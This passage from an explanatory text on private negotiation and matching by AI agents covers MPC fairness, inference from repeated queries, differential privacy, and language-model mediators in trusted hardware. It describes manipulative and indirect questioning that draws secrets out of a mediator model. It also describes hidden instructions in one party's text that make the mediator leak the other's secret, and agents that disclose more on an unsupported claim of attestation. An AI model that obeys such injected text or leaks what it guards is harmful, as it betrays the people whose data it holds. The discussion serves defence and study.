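The design relied on the three parties following the protocol and had no protection against cheating bidders. Bogetoft and colleagues judged this risk too small to justify the extra computation. The design's main benefit was that no organisation had to store the bids or take responsibility for a leak. In a survey, 78% of responding farmers agreed that keeping bids confidential was important. The auction ran every year until 2015, when the industry no longer needed it, according to Partisia's *World's First Commercial Use of Multi-Party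 Computation*. One of the auction's designers co-founded Partisia, which sells MPC.

### The first to know can quit

When Ana's and Ben's agents run a garbled circuit, Ben's agent learns the answer first if it can read the labels. It could then claim that the connection dropped and never tell Ana's agent the answer. If the answer is the midpoint price of 80 and Ben's limit is 100, Ben can work out that Ana would accept 60 and offer her 61 the next day. A protocol is fair if one side gets its result only when the other does too.

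In 1986, Richard Cleve showed in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that complete fairness is impossible in general unless most of the parties are honest. His proof concerns two computers that flip a coin by exchanging messages. At some point, one of them must have more information about the outcome than the other, and it can quit if the likely outcome is unfavorable. In a protocol with *r* rounds, a cheater can always shift the odds by an amount on the order of 1/*r*, so adding rounds reduces the advantage but never removes it. If two of three servers are honest, they can finish without the third, but two agents have no honest majority if one of them cheats.

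*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) shows that two parties can check whether Ben's limit is at least Ana's with complete fairness, meaning that neither can learn the answer and keep it from the other. The method works when the number of possible limits is small enough to go through one by one. Before this result, cryptographers had believed for two decades that two parties could compute nothing interesting with complete fairness.

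For the bicycle, the agents would count up through the possible prices. Each agent learns the answer when the count reaches its own person's limit, but can't tell when the other has learned it. If one agent quits, the other still gets an answer. For example, if Ana's agent quits at 60, Ben's agent is still waiting and treats 60 as her limit. Because 60 is below Ben's limit of 100, it correctly concludes that a deal is possible. If Ben's limit were 50, his agent would learn at 50 that no deal was possible, and if it then quit, Ana's agent would reach the same conclusion.

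This method does not extend to every calculation, but Gordon and Katz (2008), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, offer a weaker guarantee for those with few possible inputs or outputs on at least one side. The agents receive a series of results, which are plausible fakes until a secret, random round and correct from then on. Ben's agent might see 80 but cannot be sure it is the real price. If it quits, it will probably be too early or too late to gain anything. Making a lucky guess less likely requires more rounds.

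Other remedies limit what a quitter gains:

- The agents can release the key to the result a little at a time. If Ben's agent quits, Ana's can find the rest of the key by trying all possibilities, which takes about as much work as Ben's agent would need. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) gets around Cleve's result by letting the protocol depend on how long the cheater can compute.
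- Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, assume that people quit only when it benefits them. Fairness is then possible if at least one side would strictly gain from running the calculation with an ideal trusted party.

### When the auctioneer cheats

If several people want the bicycle, Ana can hold a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ben's bid affects whether he wins but not what he pays, so he has good reason to bid his real limit. But this works only if the auctioneer is honest. If the second-highest bid is 70, an auctioneer who can read the bids could invent one of 99 and make Ben pay that. CoCalc's *Secure Auctions with MPC* also mentions auctioneers who favour a bidder or leak bids.

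Bidders can protect themselves with commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Before the deadline, Ben's agent hashes his bid together with a long random number and publishes the hash. The random number stops anyone from finding the bid by trying every likely price. After the deadline, the agent reveals the bid and the random number, and everyone can check that they produce the published hash. The agent cannot change the bid, because finding another pair with the same hash is practically impossible. The auctioneer cannot alter or drop a published bid, or add one after seeing the others.

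The auctioneer could still submit fake commitments before the deadline, for example one for each price from 61 to 120. After seeing the real bids, it could open only the fake bid of 99. The rules must therefore require bidders to open every commitment or lose a deposit.

Opening the commitments in public also reveals the losing bids. Bidders can instead open them only to the auctioneer, who then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the winner and price are correct. To hide the bids from the auctioneer as well, the bidders need MPC, as in the Danish auction.

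Commitments are also useful when Ana and Ben negotiate alone. If Ben's agent quits after learning the price and asks for another run, Ana's agent can insist on the limit Ben committed to the first time, although this cannot stop Ben from coming back under another name.

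## What does the result itself give away?

When the agents split the difference, Ben can work out Ana's limit of 60 from the price of 80 and his own limit, even though no step of the calculation leaks anything. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy* that secure computation protects a secret only if the result of the agreed function doesn't give it away.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, studied the same problem in average salaries. When two people compute their average, each can subtract their own salary and find the other's. Every extra participant makes this harder. If salaries follow a bell curve and *n* bystanders take part, the result removes

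½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*)

bits of uncertainty about one person's salary, where one bit is what the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. That is half a bit with one bystander and 0.13 with five. Using realistic salary figures, Baccarini and colleagues found that five bystanders keep the loss below 5% of the initial uncertainty, and that getting it down to 1% takes 24. The bicycle sale has no bystanders.

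### Seven yes-or-no answers

The agents could compute only whether a deal is possible. If Ana enters 60 and the answer is yes, she learns that Ben would pay at least 60, but not how much more. However, her agent can learn more by running the comparison again with false limits. If it knows that Ben's limit is a whole number from 0 to 127, it can find the exact number with at most seven more comparisons.

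| Run | Limit Ana's agent enters | Is a deal possible? | What Ben's limit could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | Yes | 64 to 127 |
| 2 | 96 | Yes | 96 to 127 |
| 3 | 112 | No | 96 to 111 |
| 4 | 104 | No | 96 to 103 |
| 5 | 100 | Yes | 100 to 103 |
| 6 | 102 | No | 100 or 101 |
| 7 | 101 | No | 100 |

Each answer halves the possibilities, so a range of a million numbers would take only 20 runs. Protection against malicious parties doesn't help, because an ideal trusted party would have answered the same seven questions. Security proofs often cover only a single run. This is true of the proof for *BlindStep* (2026), a protocol for joint reasoning over private data, which relies on the surrounding application to control repeated, adaptive runs.

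*AnonPSI* (2023) examines a similar weakness in protocols that return only the size of an overlap. Suppose Ana's agent enters 200 contacts and learns that Ben shares 31 of them. If it runs the protocol again without Carla and the count drops to 30, Ana knows that Ben has Carla's number.

### Learning rankings from matches

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues studied attacks on repeated stable matching. In their model, *n* honest people face *n* attackers, who make up the whole other side of the market and share everything they learn. The honest people submit the same true rankings in every run, while the attackers can change theirs. A server runs a publicly known algorithm and returns only the matching. This server is already an ideal trusted party, so better encryption would not stop the attacks.

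Suppose Ben and Carla need rooms, and the only hosts, Ana and Emil, are working together. Ben prefers Ana, and Carla prefers Emil.

1. Both hosts rank Ben first. Any stable matching must now give Ben his favourite host, because otherwise the two would both rather have each other. The hosts see Ben paired with Ana, so they know he prefers her.
2. Both hosts rank Carla first. She gets Emil, so they know she prefers him.

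With only two hosts, a first choice also settles the second, so two runs reveal both rankings.

The same argument works for any number of people. If all the attackers rank one honest person first, that person must get their first choice. By doing this for each honest person in turn, the attackers learn every first choice in *n* runs. The proof uses only the definition of stability, so no stable matching algorithm can prevent this.

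The attackers can learn complete rankings if their side makes the proposals. Suppose Ben ranks Ana first, Emil second and Fatima third, and the three hosts already know his first choice. To find his second, Ana puts him last on her list, while Emil and Fatima put him first. Emil and Fatima both propose to Ben, and he keeps Emil. Ben would drop Emil only for Ana, and she would propose to Ben only if Carla and Dev had both refused her for other hosts. That can't happen, because Fatima is the only other host available and she can be matched with only one of them. Ben therefore stays with Emil, which reveals his second choice.

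In general, an attacker who ranks a person last reaches them only after *n* − 1 refusals, but only *n* − 2 other attackers are free to cause those refusals. Each run therefore reveals one more choice, and *n*² runs are enough to learn everything, or 900 with thirty people on each side.

If the honest side proposes, some preferences can stay hidden. When every honest person has a different first choice, each attacker receives one proposal and accepts it, and the algorithm stops. The result is the same whatever the attackers submit, so they learn only the first choices. Similarly, if ten seekers all prefer the same ten hosts to any others, and the remaining seekers and hosts are grouped in the same way, the attackers can't learn how those ten seekers rank the hosts outside their group.

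People with identical rankings have no such protection. If the attackers all submit the same list, the person ranked third on it is matched with their own third choice, and so on for every place. If the attackers shift everyone on the list by one place in each run, they learn all the rankings in *n* runs, whichever side proposes.

### How much the attacks found in real data

Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues tested the case between these extremes, with the honest side proposing. Their real data covered eight years at a university where, each year, 31 to 51 students ranked their five favourite projects out of 56 to 155. The project supervisors played the attackers. In three of the years the attack recovered all five choices of every student, and in three others it missed only one to four choices.

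The researchers had to fill in the rest of each student's ranking at random and add copies of a student to make the two sides equal, so the data were only partly real. The results were less consistent in 1,006 artificial markets with 100 people on each side. In at least half of these markets, the attackers learned the top quarter of the rankings for half the people, but for some people they learned little beyond the first choice.

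The attack on the students needed up to five runs per project, or 775 runs in the largest year. A university that allocates projects once a year would never give its supervisors that many attempts, but a service that matches flatmates on demand might allow them.

Hosts who learn rankings by refusing every direct proposal reveal what they are doing, because nobody gets a partner. In simulations, attackers did better when each refused every proposal until only one more could reach them, then accepted that one. They learned many of the rankings and left only a small fraction of people without a partner.

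### Revealing less and limiting runs

One defence is to return a less precise answer. If the circuit rounds the price to the nearest 20, Ben still sees 80, but he can conclude only that the midpoint was between 70 and 90 and that Ana's limit is between 40 and 80. However, rounding loses some sales. If the limits were 70 and 72, the midpoint of 71 would round to 80, which is more than Ben would pay. The agents could instead ask only whether both people accept a fixed price of 80, but then they would miss every deal in which both limits are above 80 or both are below 80.

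Another defence is to limit the number of runs. After researchers checked 63 billion possible phone numbers against WhatsApp's directory, the service limited how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account, according to the November 2025 update of *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*. It counts different accounts rather than lookups because ordinary users look up the same friends repeatedly. The researchers confirmed that the new measures worked by early October 2025.

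A bargain needs a much stricter limit. *AnonPSI* cites 15 queries a day as an example of a company's limit, but Ana's agent needs only seven. A limit of one run would leave at least 64 of the 128 possibilities after a well-chosen question, but Ana couldn't try again if she later decided to accept 50. Any limit also fails if her agent can come back under a new name.

Charging for runs has similar problems. At 3 per run, the full search would lose Ana money, since it would cost 21 and she would gain at most 20 by selling at 100 instead of 80. But she could stop after two runs, having paid 6 and learned that Ben would pay 96. Honest buyers who compare many sellers would also have to pay any fee high enough to prevent this.

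### Fixing the inputs in advance

The search for Ben's limit works only because Ana's agent enters a different number each time. If the agent has to commit to 60 before the first run, every later run gives the same answer. Commitments would also stop the attacks on stable matching, which need new rankings for each run.

The drawback of commitments is that people sometimes have good reasons to change their inputs. If another buyer offers Ana 70, her true minimum rises, and Ben's agent cannot tell this from the start of a search. Commitments also don't help when the group changes. If six colleagues compute their total salary and five of them repeat the calculation without Ana, the difference is her salary, although nobody changed an input. Baccarini and colleagues found that a second run reveals the least when half of the bystanders are new, about 30% as much as the first run.

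### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a result by making the result partly random. Let *x* and *y* be two sets of inputs that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means that the probability of each result is almost the same whatever Ben enters, so seeing the result reveals little about him. The δ allows for rare failures and must be very small. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, warn that if δ is around one divided by the number of people, a procedure could meet the definition while publishing a few people's complete records.

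They illustrate the idea with a survey method for embarrassing questions, which Ben's agent could use when Ana's agent asks whether his limit is at least 96. Ben's agent flips a coin and tells the truth on tails. On heads it flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. It therefore says yes with probability 3/4 if his limit is at least 96 and 1/4 if it isn't. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1. If Ana thought the two possibilities equally likely, a yes raises her estimate of the chance that his limit is at least 96 to 75%.

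The values of ε add up over repeated runs. If Ana's agent asks the same question 15 times and takes the majority answer, it will be right about 98% of the time. Dwork and Roth describe a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy, whatever the method of protection.

Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, measured how repeated queries expose medical data that an agent sends to outside services. When the agent added fresh noise to each answer, an attacker's average error in estimating the true values fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after 16. Their system, RootGuard, adds noise to each private value once and derives every later answer from the noisy version, so further queries reveal nothing new, even if several services compare what they received. The noise still makes the results less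 accurate for the user. At a strict privacy setting, the medical scores were off by 7.8% on average with RootGuard, compared with 20.3% with fresh noise.

In the bicycle sale, Ben's agent could add noise to his limit of 100 once, get 93, and use that number in every comparison. Ana's agent would then find 93 instead of 100, but she could ask for 93, which is nearly as bad for Ben. If the noisy limit were 107, his agent might accept a price he would refuse.

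Adding noise works much better for statistics about many people than for a price set by two. A standard method adds noise whose average size is the most that one person can change the result, divided by ε. Ben can change the midpoint price by up to 63.5, so with ε = 1 the noise would have an average size of 63.5, which would make a price of 80 meaningless. In an average of a thousand people's limits, each person can change the result by at most 0.127, so the noise would have an average size of only 0.127.

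### Hiding a match from everyone else

A good matching reflects what people want, so it can't hide their wishes. *Private Matchings and Allocations* (Hsu, Huang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two kinds of goods and enough copies of each for everyone. Each buyer wants only one kind. The best allocation gives all buyers what they want, so anyone who sees the full allocation knows what each of them wanted. With δ = 0, no differentially private procedure can guarantee that fewer than 1/(1 + e^ε) of the buyers get the wrong kind. That is about a quarter when ε is 1.1 and almost half when it is 0.1.

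Larger markets don't solve this problem. *Matching Under Metric Privacy* (2026) and *Lower Bounds for Private Graph Optimization Problems using Reconstruction Attacks* (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the total error of a private matching grows at least in proportion to the number of pairs. By contrast, each person's influence on an average shrinks as more people join.

Ben has to know which room he is getting, and that room has to depend on what he asked for. This does him no harm, because he already knows his own wishes. Joint differential privacy, which Hsu and colleagues use, therefore protects each person only from the others. If *x* and *y* differ only in Ben's data, it requires that

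Pr[*M*(*x*)₋Ben ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*y*)₋Ben ∈ *S*] + δ

where *M*(*x*)₋Ben is the list of everyone's results except Ben's. Even if all the others compare their results, they learn little about Ben's wishes as long as he keeps his own result to himself.

The method works like an auction with rising prices. The price of each kind of good starts at zero and goes up as agents bid for it. The system publishes only the prices, which are based on noisy counts of the bids, and each agent uses them to work out which good it gets. Nobody pays the prices, which serve only to spread people across the goods.

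The noise makes the counts slightly wrong, so the method needs many copies of each kind of item. Hsu and colleagues prove that no jointly private method can work well when every item is unique. For example, suppose there are only two rooms, north and south. Ben strongly prefers one, and Carla slightly prefers north. If an efficient procedure gives Carla the south room, she can conclude that Ben wanted north.

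*Approximately Stable, School Optimal, and Student-Truthful Many-to-One Matchings (via Differential Privacy)* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2014) adapts the Gale-Shapley algorithm in a similar way. Schools publish noisy admission thresholds, and each student takes their favourite among the schools that would admit them. Students gain almost nothing by lying about their preferences, but some places stay empty. Each school also needs many places, and the number required grows with the square root of the number of schools. The method would suit a university with large halls of residence better than sixty people with one room or one application each.

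### Agents that can ask thousands of times

A person who asked Ben seven times whether he would pay a new amount would soon annoy him. An agent can ask all seven questions in seconds, and Ben may never see them. Private matching is slower, but a run with thirty people on each side takes about 20 seconds, so the 900 runs that reveal every ranking would take five hours.

Ben's agent therefore has to keep track of everything it has already revealed. Lahjouji and Colaco describe tracking a privacy budget across a whole session, with a cap on the total ε, as an open problem. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the number of private calls in advance and counting every one, including retries and calls that return nothing. In its example, the agent drafts four prompts with up to eight attempts each, at an ε of 0.025 per attempt, so the 32 attempts use a total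 of 0.8. When the calls run out, the agent stops and fills any gaps with a standard public prompt.

Dwork and Roth note that refusing to answer can also reveal information. If Ben's agent declines only those questions whose answers would pin down his limit, Ana's agent learns that its question came close to the limit. Ben's agent can avoid this by deciding when to refuse based only on the number of questions asked.

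Deciding whose questions to count together is also hard. If Ben's agent gives each counterparty a separate budget, Ana and Emil can divide the questions between them and pool the answers. A single budget for everyone prevents that, but *Big Bird* (2025), which studies privacy budgets shared by many websites, shows that a shared limit can leak information. For example, Emil's agent could use up the rest of Ben's budget if it received a yes and leave it alone otherwise. Ana's agent could then learn which answer Emil's agent got by checking whether Ben's agent still responds.

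## Can an AI model weigh private information that its host cannot read?

PSI, stable matching and the price protocols need hours, rankings or prices as inputs, and many wishes can't be expressed in these forms. Ana might ask for a flatmate who is quiet but good company on a bad day, and add in confidence that her bad days follow hospital treatment. Ben might write that he plays the trumpet, though never after eight, and that he recently looked after his father through an illness. Judging whether the two would get on requires understanding both texts. A language model can do this, but the company that runs it would normally see everything the model reads. Engineers can avoid that by running the model on the user's device, on encrypted data or inside a TEE.

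### A model on Ana's phone

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values it learned in training. A model with eight billion parameters takes up about 4 GB at four bits each, which fits on a good phone or an ordinary laptop, so Ana's text never has to leave her device.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The models correctly answered 63% to 72% of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and common sense, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing. On questions about a short passage, they scored 0.64 to 0.81, where 1 means the model's answer used the same words as the correct one. All three models date from 2024, and current ones of the same size probably do better. Models this small could pick facts out of Ana's text, but she might not want to leave a delicate judgement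 to them.

Ana's phone holds only Ana's text, so even a better model could not weigh it against Ben's unless one phone received the other person's text. The model on each phone can instead turn its owner's text into something that the earlier protocols can compare. It might score bedtime, noise and smoking from 0 to 10, and the agents could then compare scores with fuzzy PSI. It could also produce an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two servers can measure how close two embeddings are with one secret multiplication per number, which is very little work for MPC.

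Converting a person's text into a form or an embedding loses a lot of information. A form can't record that someone is good company on a bad day unless somebody thought to include a field for it. Embeddings measure similarity, but similar people do not always get on. For example, two people who both insist on doing all the cooking would write similar texts but clash if they lived together.

### A model that works on encrypted text

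A language model mostly multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results, and homomorphic encryption allows both operations on encrypted data. For example, suppose Ana's agent uses the secret key 7 to hide the scores 2 and 3, which measure how much she minds smoke and noise. All arithmetic in this example keeps only the remainder after dividing by 1,000.

1. To hide the 2, the agent picks a random number, 123, and multiplies it by the key to get 861. It adds 200, which is the score times 100, and a small random error of 3. The total is 1,064, which leaves 64. The agent sends 123 and 64.
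2. To hide the 3, it picks 45 and adds up 315, 300 and an error of −2. It sends 45 and 613.
3. The server has to double the smoke score and add the noise score. It does this to both halves of the messages, which gives 2 × 123 + 45 = 291 and 2 × 64 + 613 = 741.
4. Ana's agent subtracts 7 × 291 = 2,037 from 741 and adds 2,000, which gives 704. The nearest hundred is 700, so the answer is 7, the same as 2 × 2 + 3.

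The server never sees a score or the key. Without the small errors, a server that guessed one score correctly could work out the key with simple algebra. But the errors grow as the server calculates, and the rounding in step 4 fails once they reach 50, so the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers periodically. Real keys contain thousands of numbers instead of one.

A model also needs other operations, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Homomorphic systems approximate these with long chains of multiplications. In MPC, the servers must exchange messages each time they check whether a total is negative.

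This is slow because the model uses nearly all its parameters for every token, a word or part of a word. According to figures that Duddu and He collected, the MPC system PUMA needs about five minutes per token to run LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and another, BumbleBee, needs about eight. THOR, a homomorphic system from 2025, took about ten minutes on a graphics processor to process 128 tokens with BERT-base, a model that is more than sixty times smaller than LLaMA-7B and cannot hold a conversation. Encrypted systems also exchange a lot of data. Iron exchanges about 285 gigabytes per run and BOLT about 60, and sending 60 gigabytes would take more than two and a half hours over a 50-megabit connection.

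In Duddu and He's tests, an unencrypted model of similar size took 1.9 seconds to produce a 48-token answer. At five minutes per token, the same answer would take four hours. That is about 7,500 times as long, although the hardware differed. A one-word verdict on Ana and Ben would need only a token or two, but the model would first have to read both texts under encryption.

### A model in sealed hardware

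Inside a TEE, the processor works on unencrypted data, so a model runs at almost normal speed. Duddu and He cite benchmarks showing a slowdown below 7%. Their own machine combined an Nvidia graphics processor with Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. AMD's counterpart is SEV-SNP.

Ana's agent has to find out what is running in the sealed area before it sends anything. This check is called remote attestation.

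1. Ana's agent sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The processor hashes the program in the sealed area. Duddu and He's system also hashes the model's parameters, which takes about a minute when the system starts.
3. The processor signs the hash and the random number with an attestation key that the hardware keeps secret.
4. Ana's agent checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The random number proves that the report is new and not a copy of an earlier one.
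5. The agent compares the hash with that of the program Ana agreed to. Changing a single parameter would produce a different hash.
6. Only then does it send Ana's text, over an encrypted connection that should end inside the sealed area.

The processor can also sign results. Duddu and He's system produces one signature covering the model, the instructions, the inputs and the answer, so Ben can later check that the model read the text he submitted. All this added less than 0.2% to the running time.

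Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found a weakness in step 6: an attacker can divert the connection so that Ana's agent checks a genuine machine but encrypts her text for a different one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected systems include Private Processing, which Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp.

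The host can also learn something from which parts of memory a program reads, as in private matching. Suppose Ana's agent searches her emails inside a TEE and opens only the relevant ones. In Duddu and He's test of a similar search, an observer who saw which records the model opened could pick out a relevant one 63% of the time. Making the model read every record in a fixed order cut this to 5%. But each record took about two to three seconds, so searching 10,000 emails this way would take more than five hours.

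*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026), a study of this technology's weaknesses, lists Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on it to run models privately. Cloud providers rent out suitable machines, so a small organisation could set up such a service without building its own hardware.

### A mediator that reads both texts and forgets them

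A model in a TEE can read Ana's text and Ben's together. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a model could stand in for the ideal trusted party on tasks too vague for cryptography. The paper calls this arrangement a trusted capable model environment. The people involved first agree on the model, its instructions, what they may submit and what it may answer. Ana and Ben might agree that each submits up to 500 words, and that the model judges whether they would live well together and answers only "yes" or "no".

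Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep nothing from one use to the next, fixed rules that the participants can verify must control its inputs and outputs, and the model must be capable of the task and free of hidden loyalties. They acknowledge that current technology only partly meets these conditions. For example, they wrote in January 2025 that operators might have to switch Nvidia's H100 and H200 processors off and on to be sure that nothing remained in memory. Full attestation also requires the operator to publish the code and the model, which rules out most leading commercial models.

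*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to selling inventions. An investor won't pay for an invention without knowing what it is, but an inventor who explains it has given it away. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Suppose an invention is worth 100 with an investor's help and 40 without it. If the investor can take any idea the inventor reveals, the inventor reveals nothing and gets 40, and the investor gets nothing.

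In their proposal, each side sends an agent into a TEE. The inventor's agent explains the invention in full, and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same moment. If either refuses, it deletes the whole conversation. This lets the inventor reveal the invention safely. If the agents split the extra 60 equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30.

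A zero-knowledge proof could show that the invention has a particular property, but the investor would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, pays for it expecting a forklift, and receives an elephant. An agent that sees the whole product would not make this mistake.

The bicycle sale differs because an agent can inspect an invention but cannot inspect the most that Ben would pay. If Ben tells the mediator that his limit is 70, the mediator cannot verify this, so the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem still applies.

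The inventor also gains nothing from the TEE if the agent still withholds information inside it. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten models answer an investor's questions about ten inventions, in 2,000 runs. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed.

| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
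| It is not in a TEE | 0.30 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.45 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o lowered its disclosure by 0.53. None of the agents was actually running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so an unsupported sentence in the instructions was enough to raise average disclosure by nearly half. A dishonest host could write the same sentence. It would be safer for ordinary code to check the attestation and refuse to connect if the check fails.

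### Can Ben manipulate the mediator?

The model that reads Ana's text also reads whatever Ben sends, so Ben could write messages that draw out her secrets. Duddu and He tested such attacks on models answering questions about private documents. Some questions came from programs that search for wording likely to make a model reveal a secret. Others asked the model to describe or spell out the secret indirectly. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist these attacks and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote it if it contained a secret.

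| Model | Secrets revealed under manipulative questions | Secrets revealed under indirect questions | Answer quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% → 3% | 64% → 2% | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% → 1% | 49% → 5% | 0.81 → 0.80 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% → 2% | 66% → 3% | 0.73 → 0.71 |

The results for the undefended models show that a TEE alone does not make a model a safe mediator, because the TEE hides the data from the host but not from anyone who can question the model. The defences worked well, but they raised the time per answer from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 when the second model rewrote something.

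These rates probably understate the leakage. The study counted only leaks of names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that software had marked in advance, so revealing Ana's bad days would not have counted. The same model, Qwen3-8B, also served as both the checker and the judge that counted the remaining leaks, so the judge may have missed the same paraphrases as the checker.

Restricting the mediator to "yes" or "no" protects Ana better, since one such answer carries at most one bit. Ben could still try to exploit that bit by hiding an instruction in his text to answer "yes" only if Ana mentions an illness. If this worked, one answer would reveal her secret, and with repeated runs he could learn much more. Limits on runs and commitments to inputs therefore matter here as much as in a price comparison.

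Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentCrypt* that no model should be responsible for guarding secrets, because even a single leak is unacceptable in regulated fields. In their system, ordinary code labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and encrypts any result so that only someone allowed to see all the inputs can open it. The agents reasoned correctly in at least 84% of 914 test scenarios, but the system preserved privacy in all 914.

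This rule would be too strict for Ana and Ben. Only Ana may read her text and only Ben may read his, so nobody could read a verdict based on both. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow exceptions for approved calculations that have their own rules, such as an average that a whole group may see. An answer limited to "yes" or "no" could be another exception, but if a language model produces the answer, its meaning again depends on whether Ben has manipulated the model.

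### Mistakes and shared biases

A mediator can also be wrong without anyone attacking it. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a network had been coloured so that no two neighbouring points had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the correct colourings. The model is now old, and they noticed that it succeeded more often when it wrote a program to do the checking. A mediator could likewise write programs to check prices and dates, and use its own judgement only for the vague parts.

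Stephenson and colleagues studied how much random error a deal can tolerate. In their model, the investor's agent sometimes offers too much or too little. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, and a spending cap limits overpayment. In one example, where the best possible invention is worth 1, the investor stops gaining on average once errors reach 0.4 without a cap or 0.6 with one.

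These results assume that errors are independent. A bias is more harmful because it pushes every decision the same way. If the mediator underrated people who write in a second language, Ben would lose flat after flat, and asking the same model again would not help. Giving each side its own agent wouldn't help much either if both ran on the same model. Deleting the conversations makes the bias harder to notice, since nobody can compare the cases afterwards.

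Attestation makes one remedy possible. Before anyone submits real data, a tenants' association could give the model thousands of pairs of invented profiles that differ only in one trait, such as spelling, and check whether the verdicts change. Ana and Ben can then use the hash to confirm that their model is the one the association tested.

### Breaking into the sealed machine

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to protect data from the machine's operator, who has the easiest physical access to the hardware. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams demonstrated attacks on TEEs that use physical access.

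- **WireTap (2025)** recovered data from SGX, an older Intel TEE, by means of a device attached to the memory.
- **Battering RAM (2025)** used a device that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the university where part of the team works. It gave the researchers access to read and change memory protected by SGX, and SecurityWeek reports that it also broke AMD's SEV-SNP.
- **TEE.fail (2025)** extended such attacks to newer servers with DDR5 memory, including those with Intel TDX. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* puts the cost of the device at under $1,000.
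- **DDRop (2026)** affects protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, say that an attacker can install their small device in minutes and, on Intel TDX, forge attestation reports.

TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report stating that an approved program is running in a sealed area when it is running on an open machine. Ana's agent would find nothing wrong in steps 4 and 5 and would send her text to someone who could read it. TEE.fail showed that the stolen keys also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which many private AI services need.

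The manufacturers reply that they never promised their products would withstand physical attacks. Intel (2025) said it would not register a formal vulnerability for WireTap or Battering RAM, though an optional mode on newer chips gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the attack of that name did not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan any mitigations. Customers therefore have to trust whoever controls the building, which is much of what they hoped to avoid.

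Other attacks need only control of the host's software. Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed what users had typed to a language model in Intel TDX by watching how the program used memory while it split the text into tokens. The splitting happens before the text reaches the graphics processor, so protecting that processor does not help. They also built a version of the splitting step that hides the memory pattern, with an acceptable slowdown. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) likewise says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak.

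On AMD machines, an attack named Fabricked read and changed protected memory and forged attestation reports with a 100% success rate, Tom's Hardware reported. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved similar results by a different method. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on AMD machines can recover data from confidential virtual machines, and AMD has registered this as a vulnerability. The manufacturers treat software flaws more seriously than physical ones. For example, AMD released fixes for an earlier flaw, which it described in *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. But a fix protects Ana only if the operator installs it and her agent rejects machines without it.

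Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret can be before hardware of this kind stops being safe. They divide the secret among several TEE providers, so that *k* of them would have to conspire to read it. If each breach has a probability *p* of being noticed and each guilty provider then pays a penalty *C*, the secret is safe up to a value of

*k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

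With three providers and a 50% chance of noticing each breach, the limit is 21 times the penalty. But an operator who fits a small device to its own server may leave little trace, and if the chance of noticing is 1%, the limit falls to about 9% of the penalty. Dividing the secret also protects it only in storage, because the model has to read the whole text in one place unless the providers run the model under MPC, which takes several minutes per token.

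The flatmate search might still pass this test, since few people would tamper with a server to read one person's profile. A service that held a million profiles would be a much more attractive target.

### What a future quantum computer could read

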